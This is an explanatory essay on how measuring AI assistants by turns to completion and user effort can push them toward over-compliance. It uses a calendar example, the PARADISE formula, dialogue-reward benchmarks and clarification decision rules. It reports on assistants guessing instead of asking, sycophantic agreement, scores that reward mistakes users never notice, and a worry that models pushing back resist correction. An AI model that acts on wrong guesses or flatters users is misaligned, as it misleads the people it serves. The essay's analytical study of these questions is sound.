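# Turns to task completion as a measure of AI assistants, and whether it encourages over-compliance

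## What is being counted, and what over-compliance means

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model that answers questions and carries out tasks for a user. Developers can compare a new version with the last by measuring how many exchanges a user needs to complete a task and how much effort the user puts in. A question or objection from the assistant adds an exchange, and a refusal can end the conversation with nothing done. A developer who trains or selects assistants on these measures may therefore end up with assistants that go along with requests they should have questioned, disputed or declined.

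### The Friday meeting

Suppose a user tells an assistant with access to her calendar, "Move my Friday meeting to next week." She has two meetings on Friday, a budget review and a call with a supplier, and her request could mean either. The assistant's best guess is the budget review, with a 60% chance of being right.

If the guess is right, the assistant moves the budget review and reports the change, so the task takes one reply. If it is wrong, the user writes back that she meant the supplier call, and the assistant restores the review and moves the call in a second reply. Everyone invited to the budget review may have received two notices about a meeting that ended up at its original time. An assistant that first asks "The budget review or the supplier call?" also takes two replies, since it moves the right meeting and reports the change after she answers.

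| What happens | Replies from the assistant | Messages from the user | Changes to the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| It guesses rightly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It guesses wrongly and she corrects it | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It asks first | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It guesses wrongly and she does not notice | 1 | 1 | 1, to the wrong meeting |

A plain count of replies gives the botched exchange and the careful one the same score. It also favours guessing, because a right guess saves a reply and a wrong one takes no more replies than asking. If she never reads the confirmation, a wrong guess looks exactly like a right one in the log, and the mistake only comes to light when the supplier rings on Friday afternoon.

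Requests like hers are common. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people cannot state in advance everything that might matter to them. They also often leave out what seems obvious. It seemed obvious to her which of Friday's meetings to move, because she had only ever considered moving one.

### Turns and effort

A turn is one reply by the assistant to the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, marks the end of a turn with a yes-or-no field on every assistant message, which indicates whether the assistant is done acting and is handing back control. Before then, the assistant may call tools, for example to look up Friday's events and edit one of them. These tool calls are steps and don't count as turns, so one turn can include a great many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI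 agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, now works on its own for longer than it used to. A single turn can therefore include a lot of work, and much of it may be misdirected if the agent misread the request at the start.

Turns to success is the number of turns from the user's request until the task counts as done. *From Simulation to Strategy* (2025), a study of a sales agent that had to work out what customers wanted, averaged this number over successful conversations only and reported the success rate beside it. The success rate is necessary because an agent that succeeds only with the easy customers will have a low average number of turns.

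User effort is the time, reading, writing and repetition an exchange requires of the user, and developers can log it or ask about it in a survey. It does not always rise and fall with the number of turns. *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026), a test for agents that work by voice and text, includes an effort score that counts the times a user has to repeat, correct or restate something, as in "No, I said Boston." The wrong guess about Friday adds one correction to that score, while the question adds nothing because her answer supplies a detail she had not given before. This score therefore favours asking where the turn count favours guessing, though a survey of how tedious she found the exchange might well agree with the turn count.

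Turns spent correcting a misunderstanding after the assistant has acted on it are called repair.

### Questions, objections and refusals

A clarifying question is one the assistant asks before acting because the request is ambiguous or is missing information the assistant needs. An example is "The budget review or the supplier call?" Asking "Shall I go ahead?" after an unambiguous request doesn't count, because the assistant is only asking for permission.

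Pushback means telling the user that their claim or plan is mistaken, before or instead of going along with it. If the supplier's contract lapses on Monday, an assistant that points this out before moving the call is pushing back. OpenAI's Model Spec compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who does not say yes to everything but respects the user's final decision. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It similarly says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns and should then attempt the fix the user's way.

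*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that people can no longer correct or stop a model that pushes back on instructions. That seems too strong for most of what assistants do, because an assistant that objects and then does as it is told leaves the user in charge. The warning is convincing when the assistant objects instead of acting and the user has no way to insist.

Refusal is declining all or part of a request. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models turn down requests in categories such as violent crime and specialized advice, the models complied fully 17% of the time and partially another 4%. A log that records tasks only as done or not done has no category for partial compliance.

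### Over-compliance and justified initiative

Over-compliance is carrying out or agreeing with a request when asking, objecting or declining would have served the user or others better. The definition includes others because the person giving an order is not always the one it harms. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a passenger who orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn so they can reach a hospital sooner, and the robot does not comply. That case is debatable, and the same paper recommends a chain of command through which the user can override a machine's objection.

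The fair way to judge what "would have served better" is by what the assistant knew when it acted. If we judged by results, the same guess would be sound or faulty depending on luck. An assistant that moves a twelve-person budget review on a guess it is 60% sure of has over-complied, even if the guess turns out to be right.

Sycophancy, a related fault, is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) extends it beyond factual error to any affirmation of a user's beliefs, preferences or self-image that displaces independent judgment, but excludes politeness, warmth and genuine agreement. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show sycophancy,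 and a grader also has to judge whether it was warranted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each claim a user makes for validity, stakes and openness, so that a grader can tell proper agreement from agreement where a correction was due. Sycophancy overlaps with over-compliance, but an assistant that moves the wrong meeting without comment is over-compliant without being sycophantic.

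A guess is justified initiative, not over-compliance, when the assistant acts on a safe default and tells the user what the default was. The Friday request, for example, has a second gap, since "next week" names neither a day nor an hour. An assistant that picks the same hour on the following Friday, and says so, has filled the gap sensibly, and most users would find a question about it tiresome.

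Two examples in the Model Spec show when OpenAI wants an assistant to answer right away and when it should ask first. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant a different one. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card to a husband, it should first ask about the tone and any memories worth including. The user can correct the wrong Rochester in one sentence, but a generic card hardly advances the task. The general rule is to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to take special care over anything irreversible, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse.

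OpenAI's advice to developers has not always spelled out that care. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* tells an agent not to ask the human to clarify assumptions, because "you can always adjust later", but to proceed on the most reasonable assumption and document it afterwards. That reason holds only where adjusting later is possible. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, for a newer family of models, still tells the agent to keep going, but its assumptions must be "reasonable, reversible" and stated. The agent should stop to clarify if the scope changes significantly, if it is concretely blocked, if the user has a decision to make, or before it does anything irreversible or destructive.

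By that standard, whether the assistant should ask in the Friday case depends on who else is on the invitation. If both entries are private reminders, the assistant can move one, say which, and put it back on request. If moving an entry sends an automatic notice to a dozen colleagues, the assistant can't take back the notice even if it restores the entry, which is a good reason to ask first.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague queries into asking a clarifying question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed the ambiguity. A turn count can't distinguish the last two, because the agent finishes in one turn either way, but only a stated assumption gives the user a chance to catch a mistake.

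### How a measure shapes an assistant

A measure affects a model's behaviour only when someone uses it to train or choose a model. One route is preference training, which adjusts a model towards replies that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the wider procedure, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals may cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. A turn count could be one of these signals. Even if it isn't, it could still have an influence if raters prefer replies that look finished.

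Developers run A/B tests after training, giving randomly chosen users different versions of a product and comparing their behaviour. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Developers use such tests to choose among candidate models, so the tests can reinforce whatever training favoured or stop it from shipping.

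Much testing, and a growing share of training, replaces people with simulated users, which are language models that play the user. In RegretBench, a test of clarifying questions introduced in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the simulator has a hidden intent and a persona that determine its replies to the assistant's questions. For the Friday request, the hidden intent would be the supplier call, which the simulator would reveal when the assistant asks. Developers most often make a simulator by prompting an ordinary assistant model to act as a user. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) notes that such simulators can keep to the task but do not behave much like people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which trained a separate assistant with each of several simulators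 and then tested the assistants with human participants, concludes that the choice of simulator directly shapes the resulting assistant. An assistant will learn different things depending on, for example, how patient the simulated user is with questions and whether it always notices a wrongly moved meeting.

### The case for fewer turns

The turn count is still a reasonable measure, because every exchange takes users' time and attention. Someone who has to answer four questions to move a meeting would have done better to move it herself. *MAC* (2025), a system in which several models share the work of clarifying a request, reports average turns per conversation to check how much its questions burden users. Ta and colleagues note that an assistant that answers too early may misunderstand, while one that asks for too long wastes the user's effort. Needless questions can also make necessary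 ones less useful. OpenAI warns in its Model Spec that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train people to approve everything automatically.

Treating more interactions as success can also give absurd results. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) comes from a team working on assistants for older adults, which used to measure success by counting interactions. Then a participant asked during a setup session, "Do I have to do anything or will it just work?" An assistant that just worked would have scored badly, because few interactions counted as low engagement.

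Some companies describe their aims in terms close to that participant's. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This is a completion goal, unlike the goals of products that profit from longer conversations, but OpenAI does not claim to minimize turns. It also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. Its statement includes an example that calls for a longer exchange, in which someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend and ChatGPT should ask questions and help the person think it through instead of giving an answer.

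The goal is reasonable, but it is unclear whether optimizing hard for fewer turns or lower user effort reduces useful questions, objections and refusals as well as unnecessary ones. A fall in the number of questions cannot answer this, because an assistant whose guess about Friday improves from 60% to 95% should ask less. The evidence has to come from cases where asking, objecting or declining was better. The results may well differ among the three, since a question about Friday delays the result by one turn, while a refusal withholds it.

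## How turn counts and effort scores are calculated

Counting turns takes a few lines of code. Combining turns and results in one score is harder, because someone has to decide how many extra turns a better result is worth. Danieli and Gerbino faced this problem in 1995 when they compared two telephone systems that gave train times. The system that checked what it had heard gave more callers the right answer, but its conversations were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell whether the difference in accuracy or in length mattered more.

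*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) is the best-known method for weighing success against length. It uses callers' satisfaction ratings to work out how much weight each should have.

### The PARADISE formula

The evaluator first writes the task down as a list of facts that the caller and the system must exchange. For a simple train enquiry these are the departure city, the arrival city, morning or evening, and the departure time. Each test caller gets a scenario with known correct values, and after the calls the evaluator checks how many of the exchanged values match. The matching share is P(A). Some values would match by luck, and P(E) is the share that chance alone would produce, which the evaluator estimates from how often each value appears in the answer key. Task success is then the kappa coefficient:

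$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

Kappa is 0 when the system does no better than chance and 1 when everything matches. If 79.5% of values match and 7.9% would match by chance, kappa is 0.777. Correcting for chance makes it fairer to compare a system that chooses among four cities with one that chooses among thousands.

The costs, written $c_i$, can be anything a good conversation should have less of. Walker and colleagues mention turns, elapsed time, and inappropriate or repair utterances. Their example counts utterances by both speakers, not turns. An utterance in that example is roughly a sentence, so "Do you want to leave from Trento? Yes or No?" is one turn but two utterances.

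Seconds, utterances and kappa are on different scales, so the evaluator converts each to a Z score, the distance from the sample average in standard deviations:

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x}$$

A call of 23 utterances, in a sample that averages 38.6 with a standard deviation of 18.9, gets −0.83. The overall score is

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

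To find the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$, the evaluator asks callers how satisfied they were and runs a multiple linear regression, which picks the weights that best predict the ratings. The evaluator then removes costs that don't contribute significantly and refits the formula. After that, the formula can predict satisfaction from the other measurements without another survey.

One drawback is that the score depends on the other calls in the sample. The same call scores better among long calls than among short ones, so a 0.44 in one study cannot be compared with a 0.44 in another.

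### Two train agents

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for sixteen callers, eight for each of two agents. Agent A confirms explicitly. If a caller asks to go from Torino to Milano and the agent mishears Torino as Trento, it asks her whether she wants to go from Trento to Milano, yes or no. Agent B includes what it heard in its next question, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?", and relies on the caller to notice that the city is wrong and say so.

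| Average per caller | Agent A (explicit) | Agent B (implicit) |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction rating | 2 | 3.5 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The regression keeps two terms, kappa with a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances with a weight of 0.78, which together explain 92% of the variance in satisfaction. Agent A's kappa is 0.24 standard deviations above the average for all sixteen callers, and its repair count is 0.69 above. Its score is therefore 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69, or −0.44, and Agent B's is 0.44. Agent A scores lower even though it gets the facts right more often, but the difference is significant only at p < .07, which Walker and colleagues call a trend.

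Total length has no weight in the final formula, but these data can't show that callers forgive a long conversation if it contains few corrections. Length and repair have a correlation of 0.91, so the regression can hardly separate their effects. If length replaces repair in a fit to the same sixteen rows, the formula still explains 87% of the variance, with weights of 0.23 on kappa and 0.81 on length. An evaluator who had not labelled the repairs would have blamed length and might well have told the developers to cut the questions.

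The scores also depend on which utterances are labelled as repair. In the sample call with Agent A, ten of the 23 utterances count as repair, including the agent's question "Do you want to leave from Torino?" and the caller's "Yes." In the sample call with Agent B, the caller corrects the city and gives the time of day in one sentence, which counts as half a repair because it serves two purposes. Neither agent had looked up a train at that point. If repair starts only once the assistant has acted on a misunderstanding, most of Agent A's repairs would count instead as checks before acting, and the case against Agent A looks much weaker.

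### What real callers' ratings showed

When the PARADISE team fitted the formula to real calls, efficiency predicted satisfaction less well than people had assumed. In calls to the email reader ELVIS, satisfaction depended on how accurately the system recognized speech, whether callers believed they had completed the task, and elapsed time. In calls to a train timetable service, no efficiency measure was a significant predictor. In both cases the fitted formula included callers' belief that they had finished, but not kappa. This makes unnoticed mistakes harder to detect, since a caller with the wrong information may believe she has finished.

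*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes the team's larger follow-up, which covered 544 conversations on three systems. A formula fitted to 90% of the conversations explained about half the variance in the remaining 10%. A formula fitted to ELVIS alone explained 55% of the variance for the train service but 36% for a voice-dialling system. One fitted to novices explained only 4% of the variance among experienced users, so the effect of an extra exchange seems to depend on how experienced the user is.

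Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), tried to exclude the effects of speech recognition. In two experiments with a weather service, a hidden person took the place of the speech recognizer. The first had 76 users, whose satisfaction fell mainly with the number of times the service said it had no data. The second had 68 users and a new program to manage the conversation. Satisfaction fell with elapsed time and with the share of the system's moves that checked something already discussed, and it rose with kappa. The two formulas for satisfaction had no predictor in common. They explained 58% and 26% of the variance, after Hajdinjak and Mihelič had removed about a tenth of the data as outliers.

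The result on checking suggests, at most, that people dislike unnecessary checks. It is the closest these studies come to evidence that people dislike being asked questions, but kappa was close to 1 in both experiments because a human was listening, so there were few errors for the checks to catch. The checks also covered what the user had already said, whereas a clarifying question asks for new information.

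### From a score to a training reward

Developers can use a formula that scores conversations as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that lead to higher rewards. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* did this for ELVIS. The researchers had 73 people hold 219 conversations with a version that chose among its strategies at random, then fitted a PARADISE formula to the results. They used the formula to score the end of each conversation, so the reward had some connection to what users had told them.

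Other researchers have set the weights by hand. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, built a set of tests in which simulated users look for restaurants or laptops. Their reward is

$$R = 20 \cdot \mathbb{1}(\mathcal{D}) - T$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\mathcal{D})$ is 1 if the system met the user's goal and 0 if not, and $T$ is the number of turns, up to a limit of 25. Success in six turns earns 14 and failure in six turns earns −6, so one extra turn costs as much as a fall of five percentage points in the success rate. The reward takes no account of how a conversation failed. Giving the user the wrong restaurant costs no more than admitting that none turned up.

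This kind of reward can rank systems in a different order than their success rates do. The benchmark's "unfriendly" users are the hardest to help because they volunteer hardly any information. The results below are for the four most successful systems with these users, in a search for restaurants in Cambridge with a 15% error rate in what the system understood. The average number of turns can be calculated from the other two figures.

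| System | Success rate | Turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 95.9% | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| GP-SARSA (trained) | 93.8% | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| eNAC (trained) | 91.6% | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| DQN (trained) | 90.7% | 7.8 | 10.3 |

The system that helped the most users has the lowest reward of the four. A developer who chose by reward would take eNAC and accept a failure rate about twice as high, 8.4% instead of 4.1%, to save 1.7 turns. Averaged over all 18 tasks in the benchmark, though, the handwritten rules have the highest success rate and reward. The success and reward rankings differ where most systems already succeed and dialogue length accounts for much of the remaining difference. The figures don't show what happened in the handwritten rules' extra turns, some of which may have been wasted.

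Other versions of the reward use different values. Gao, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval*, give 30 points for success, −10 for failure and −1 for each turn "to encourage pithy exchanges". Success is worth 40 points more than failure, so an extra turn lowers the expected reward only as much as a drop of 2.5 percentage points in the success rate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking*, use 1 for success and −0.05 per turn, which is the 2017 formula divided by 20. They state the assumption behind the penalty, that a shorter dialogue is better.

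Chen and colleagues trained the part of a system that tracks what the user wants. On the harder of their two test sets, the new tracker cut the average conversation from 6.6 turns to 4.1, but success fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. The reward, which includes a penalty on turns, still rose from 0.42 to 0.51. They then trained the part that decides what to say as well, and success reached 79.5% in 4.3 turns, compared with 75.4% in 6.6 turns for the old tracker with the same amount of training. A penalty on turns therefore doesn't have to lower success, but a higher reward alone doesn't show whether it has.

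Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues (2021), in *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, reviewed the literature and found no established basis for linking shorter dialogues to a better experience, and they add that the opposite may be true. They think short conversations suit someone checking a bank balance, but that it would be a mistake to penalize length without considering what the conversation is about.

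### Measures of user effort

A turn count gives every exchange the same weight, however much effort it takes. The simplest way to measure effort is to ask the user. Dixon, Freeman and Toman introduced the Customer Effort Score in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2010. Customers rated how much effort they personally had to put in to get their request handled, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The three argued that companies win more loyalty by reducing customers' effort than by delighting them.

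Some customers misread 5 as the best mark on the effort score and gave it to service they liked. A revised version asks how strongly customers agree that the company made it easy to handle their issue. The score's ability to predict whether customers will stay is also in doubt. In 2015, De Haan, Verhoef and Wiesel compared several such measures among customers of 93 firms and found that the share of highly satisfied customers was the best overall predictor of who stayed.

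Effort scores can also miss mistakes by an assistant that acts on the user's behalf, because the survey usually arrives as soon as the exchange ends. A user who hasn't yet noticed that the assistant moved the wrong meeting will truthfully report almost no effort.

Low effort is also a weak guide to whether the task got done. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) cites a meta-analysis by Hornbæk and Law, who found an average correlation of about 0.2 among efficiency, effectiveness and satisfaction in usability studies. They thought this too weak to justify combining the measures into one score. Sauro and Kindlund had earlier reported stronger correlations, but Hornbæk and Law suspected these came from small samples and simple measures of single tasks.

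One way to measure effort from a log, without a survey, is to count the tokens (words and word fragments that language models process) a user reads and writes. For simplicity, the Friday request can be measured in words. If the assistant asks "The budget review or the supplier call?", the user reads seven words and writes three, "The supplier call." If it guesses wrongly, she reads "I've moved your budget review to next Friday at 10" and writes "No, I meant the supplier call." The number of turns is the same, but the total rises from ten words to sixteen. However, a token count misses the effort of working out what to answer, and it counts a long report that the user asked for as a burden.

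Customer service departments mostly track outcomes instead. The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a handover to a human employee. The resolution rate is the share in which the customer's problem is counted as solved, so it depends heavily on how "solved" is defined. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged 99 cents for each conversation its Fin agent resolved. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left after the answer without asking for more help.

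The second half of that rule is useful because few users say when an answer has helped. But Fellows and colleagues point out that a user who ends a conversation may not have got what they came for. They recommend tracking the dropout rate, the share of users who leave before reaching an outcome. An abandoned conversation raises containment just as a solved problem does, and it can also raise the resolution rate if the customer leaves after an answer. Both figures may rise even when the customer has given up on the assistant and phones the company the next day.

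### How the counting rule picks the winner

Suppose 100 users make the Friday request. One assistant always guesses which meeting to move and is right for 60 users, while the other 40 give up after its first reply. A second assistant always asks, and moves the right meeting for all 100 in two turns. Which assistant scores better depends on how the calculation treats the 40 users who gave up.

| Rule | Guessing | Asking | Better score |
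|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns, successes only | 1.0 | 2.0 | Guessing |
| All turns divided by number of successes | 1.67 | 2.0 | Guessing |
| Average turns, each failure entered as 25 | 10.6 | 2.0 | Asking |
| 20 × success rate − average turns | 11 | 18 | Asking |
| The same, with users who give up counted as successes | 19 | 18 | Guessing |

Averaging turns over successes only leaves out the 40 failures and gives the guessing assistant a perfect score. Dividing all the turns by the number of successes includes the failures, but each adds only the one turn it lasted. Counting each failure as 25 turns, the limit in the 2017 benchmark, makes asking look far better than guessing, though the size of the gap depends on an arbitrary number. The last two rows use the same reward and differ only in how they count the people who gave up. That decision is easy to miss, for instance if a logging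 system marks every conversation as finished after an hour of silence.

The evaluator also has to decide who judges whether a task succeeded. If users do, those who never noticed the wrong meeting will report success. If half of the 40 didn't notice, the guessing assistant's reported success rate rises from 60% to 80%. Deriu and colleagues list other problems with users' judgments. Test users forget parts of the task they were given and so misjudge whether they completed it, and voluntary feedback from real users tends to come from the better conversations. Users may also have different standards. Fellows and colleagues suggest that an expert may consider a task resolved with less detail than a novice would need.

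Outside judges rate more consistently than users but know less about what the user wanted. In one comparison that Deriu and colleagues report, experts' ratings of conversations had a correlation of 0.66 with the users' own. That is fairly good agreement on quality, but it doesn't show whether the assistant did what the user intended, such as moving the right meeting. A language model acting as judge also can't detect a wrong guess that the user missed unless someone tells it the user's intention, which is possible with a simulated user but rarely with a real one.

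An assistant can also lower the count by asking all its questions at once. Suppose it needs to know which meeting to move, to what day, at what hour, in which room, and whether to notify the guests. Asking these one at a time and then confirming takes six turns, while asking them all in one reply and then confirming takes two. That may be a real improvement for a busy user, who can answer everything together. But it can also make her answer an unnecessary question. If she had first answered "the supplier call", the assistant could have skipped the question about the room, since a phone call doesn't need one.

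## When a clarifying question is worth a turn

An assistant that is unsure which Friday meeting to move has to weigh the trouble a wrong guess would cause against the trouble of a question. Call the probability that its best guess is right $p$, the cost of a wrong guess $L$, and the cost of a question that settles the matter $c$. A guess goes wrong with probability $1-p$, so guessing costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Asking costs $c$ every time, but the assistant then moves the right meeting. It should therefore ask when

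$$(1-p)L > c$$

which is the same as saying that $p$ is below $1 - c/L$. At 60% confidence, a question is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than 2.5 times as much as the question. At 95%, the mistake has to cost more than 20 times as much.

Suppose the user needs 15 seconds to read and answer the question, and 30 seconds to correct a wrong guess. Guessing takes up 12 seconds of her time on average, so the assistant should guess if her time is all that matters.

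### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped set up appointments. For each message, LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want the calendar, then opened it, asked first, or did nothing.

Horvitz gives every outcome a value between 0 and 1. If $u(A,G)$ is the value of acting when the user has the goal in question, and $u(A,\neg G)$ the value of acting when she doesn't, then acting is worth

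$$p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

where $p$ is now the probability that she has the goal. The values of asking and of doing nothing have the same form, and the program picks the highest of the three. Plotted against $p$, each is a straight line, and the best choice changes where the lines cross.

In an invented example, opening a calendar the user wants is worth 1, as is doing nothing when she doesn't want it. Opening an unwanted calendar is worth 0, failing to open a wanted one is worth 0.5, and asking is worth 0.9 either way. If LookOut can't ask, it should open the calendar when $p$ is above 67%. If it can ask, it should do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 90%, and open the calendar above 90%. The upper threshold is the rule $1 - c/L$ with $c = 0.1$ and $L = 1$. An assistant that has just received a request rarely needs the lower threshold, since the user evidently wants something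 done.

The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is absorbed in another task, so the program should be more certain before it acts. LookOut's users could set the values or choose the two thresholds directly.

Ta and colleagues, whose RegretBench tests clarifying questions, credit Zhang and Choi with treating clarification by language models as a decision that weighs the benefit of asking against the burden. Zhang and Choi's *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) points out that the probabilities of what the user might mean differ from request to request, and that an assistant needs good estimates of them to avoid unnecessary questions. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues have the model estimate how much better its best action would be after an answer than before it, and ask only if the expected improvement outweighs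 the burden of the question. When the answer is certain to reveal what the user means, that improvement is $(1-p)L$.

Dong and colleagues also tested a simpler policy of asking questions until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. In a game where correctly identifying an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, the best-scoring threshold was 90% when each question deducted 0.02 points and 50% when it deducted 0.10. The best threshold fell as the deduction rose, as the formula predicts, which is a good reason not to give an assistant one confidence threshold for every task.

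People seem to follow the rule roughly. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify*, gave about 120 people scenarios such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants were much more inclined to ask when there was more than one cabinet, and somewhat more inclined when a mistake would have worse consequences, such as when the task was to break down a door with a sledgehammer. But they were no more inclined to ask with three possibilities than with two, although a blind guess among three is more likely to be wrong.

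A second experiment, with 125 people, included an option that the formula leaves out, which is to cover every possibility instead of asking. A customer asks a bartender what drinks there are, without saying whether they want a cocktail or a soft drink. Participants who were unsure of the customer's taste tended to list everything when the menu was short, and asked only when it was long. An assistant can also do this when giving information, for example by naming colleges in both Rochesters. With the Friday request, though, covering both possibilities would mean moving both meetings.

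### Counting only turns

If we count only turns, then $c$ is one turn and $L$ is $k$, the number of repair turns after a wrong guess. Guessing takes $1 + (1-p)k$ turns on average, and asking takes 2.

| Repair turns after a wrong guess | Guessing, right 30% of the time | Guessing, right 60% | Guessing, right 95% | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.15 | 2 |
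| 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 2 |

At 60% confidence, guessing takes fewer turns on average than asking if repairing a wrong guess takes one turn, and more if it takes three. The two are equal when repair takes 2.5 turns. The first row, where repair takes one turn, is troubling because guessing takes fewer turns at any confidence above zero. An assistant optimized only for turn count would never ask in such cases, even if most of its guesses were wrong.

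Acting without asking may be reasonable where corrections are easy. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking with the value of acting, and counts a user's later correction as one of the benefits of acting. It was tested on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. When that user could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often estimated that a clarifying question would add nothing, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than when its first answer was final.

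The result depends on two features of the test. A wrong factual answer does no harm before it is corrected, and the simulated user was programmed to correct any answer that didn't match what it meant. But if an assistant makes a mistake when scheduling a meeting with a dozen guests, the mistake can inconvenience them before anyone corrects it, and the user may not read the confirmation.

In simulated cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied about as many preferences as a system that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions.

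### Adding a reward for success

Most developers would combine turn counts with other measures, such as task success. The 2017 restaurant benchmark gave 20 points for success and took off one per turn. Suppose a guess is right with probability $p$ and a wrong guess fails the task. Guessing then earns $20p - 1$ points on average, while asking first and succeeding on the second turn earns $20 - 2 = 18$. Asking scores higher whenever $p$ is below 0.95, so a penalty on turns need not discourage questions.

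Asking loses its advantage if users can correct wrong guesses quickly. Every task then eventually succeeds, so the two policies differ only in the number of turns. If a correction takes one turn, guessing with a 60% chance of being right earns 18.6 points, slightly more than asking. If correcting a guess really is so little trouble for the user, guessing should score higher.

Mistakes that nobody notices are a more serious problem. Suppose users notice only a fraction $d$ of wrong guesses, and the score counts the rest as successes. The recorded success rate is then $1 - d(1-p)$, so guessing earns

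$$20\,[1 - d(1-p)] - 1 = 19 - 20d(1-p)$$

Asking still earns 18, so it wins only if $20d(1-p)$ exceeds 1. At $p = 0.6$ that means $d$ must be above 12.5%.

| Wrong guesses that users notice | Recorded success of guessing at 60% | Score for guessing at 60% | Asking scores higher when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 11 | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | 15 | 90% |
| 25% | 90% | 17 | 80% |
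| 12.5% | 95% | 18 | 60% |
| 5% | 98% | 18.6 | 0% (never) |

The assistant moves the right meeting 60% of the time in every row. Only the users' attention changes, and by the last row guessing scores higher than asking, however unlikely the guess is to be right. A bigger reward for success helps somewhat. With 40 points between success and failure, as in the reward Gao and colleagues describe, the break-even value of $d$ at 60% confidence falls to 6.25%. But if users notice nothing, no reward for success can make asking score higher, because guessing has the same recorded success rate and takes one turn fewer.

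### How often users notice

The best large count of unnoticed failures comes from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which used a language model to label 100,000 English conversations between ChatGPT and its users from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations, the problem was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed. One of the most common patterns was one Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's but its reply is plausible enough that neither comments on the difference.

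That 12% and the break-even figure of 12.5% measure different things. The labels cover every sort of failure, including factual errors, and they record whether users reacted, not whether they noticed. Most of the conversations also had only one user message, so the user had no chance to complain in a later one. Among conversations with several messages, the invisible share was 50%. If $d$ were one half, asking would still be much better at 60% confidence. For a score computed from logs, though, whether users react matters more than whether they notice, because a user who spots the mistake and leaves silently may look just like a satisfied one.

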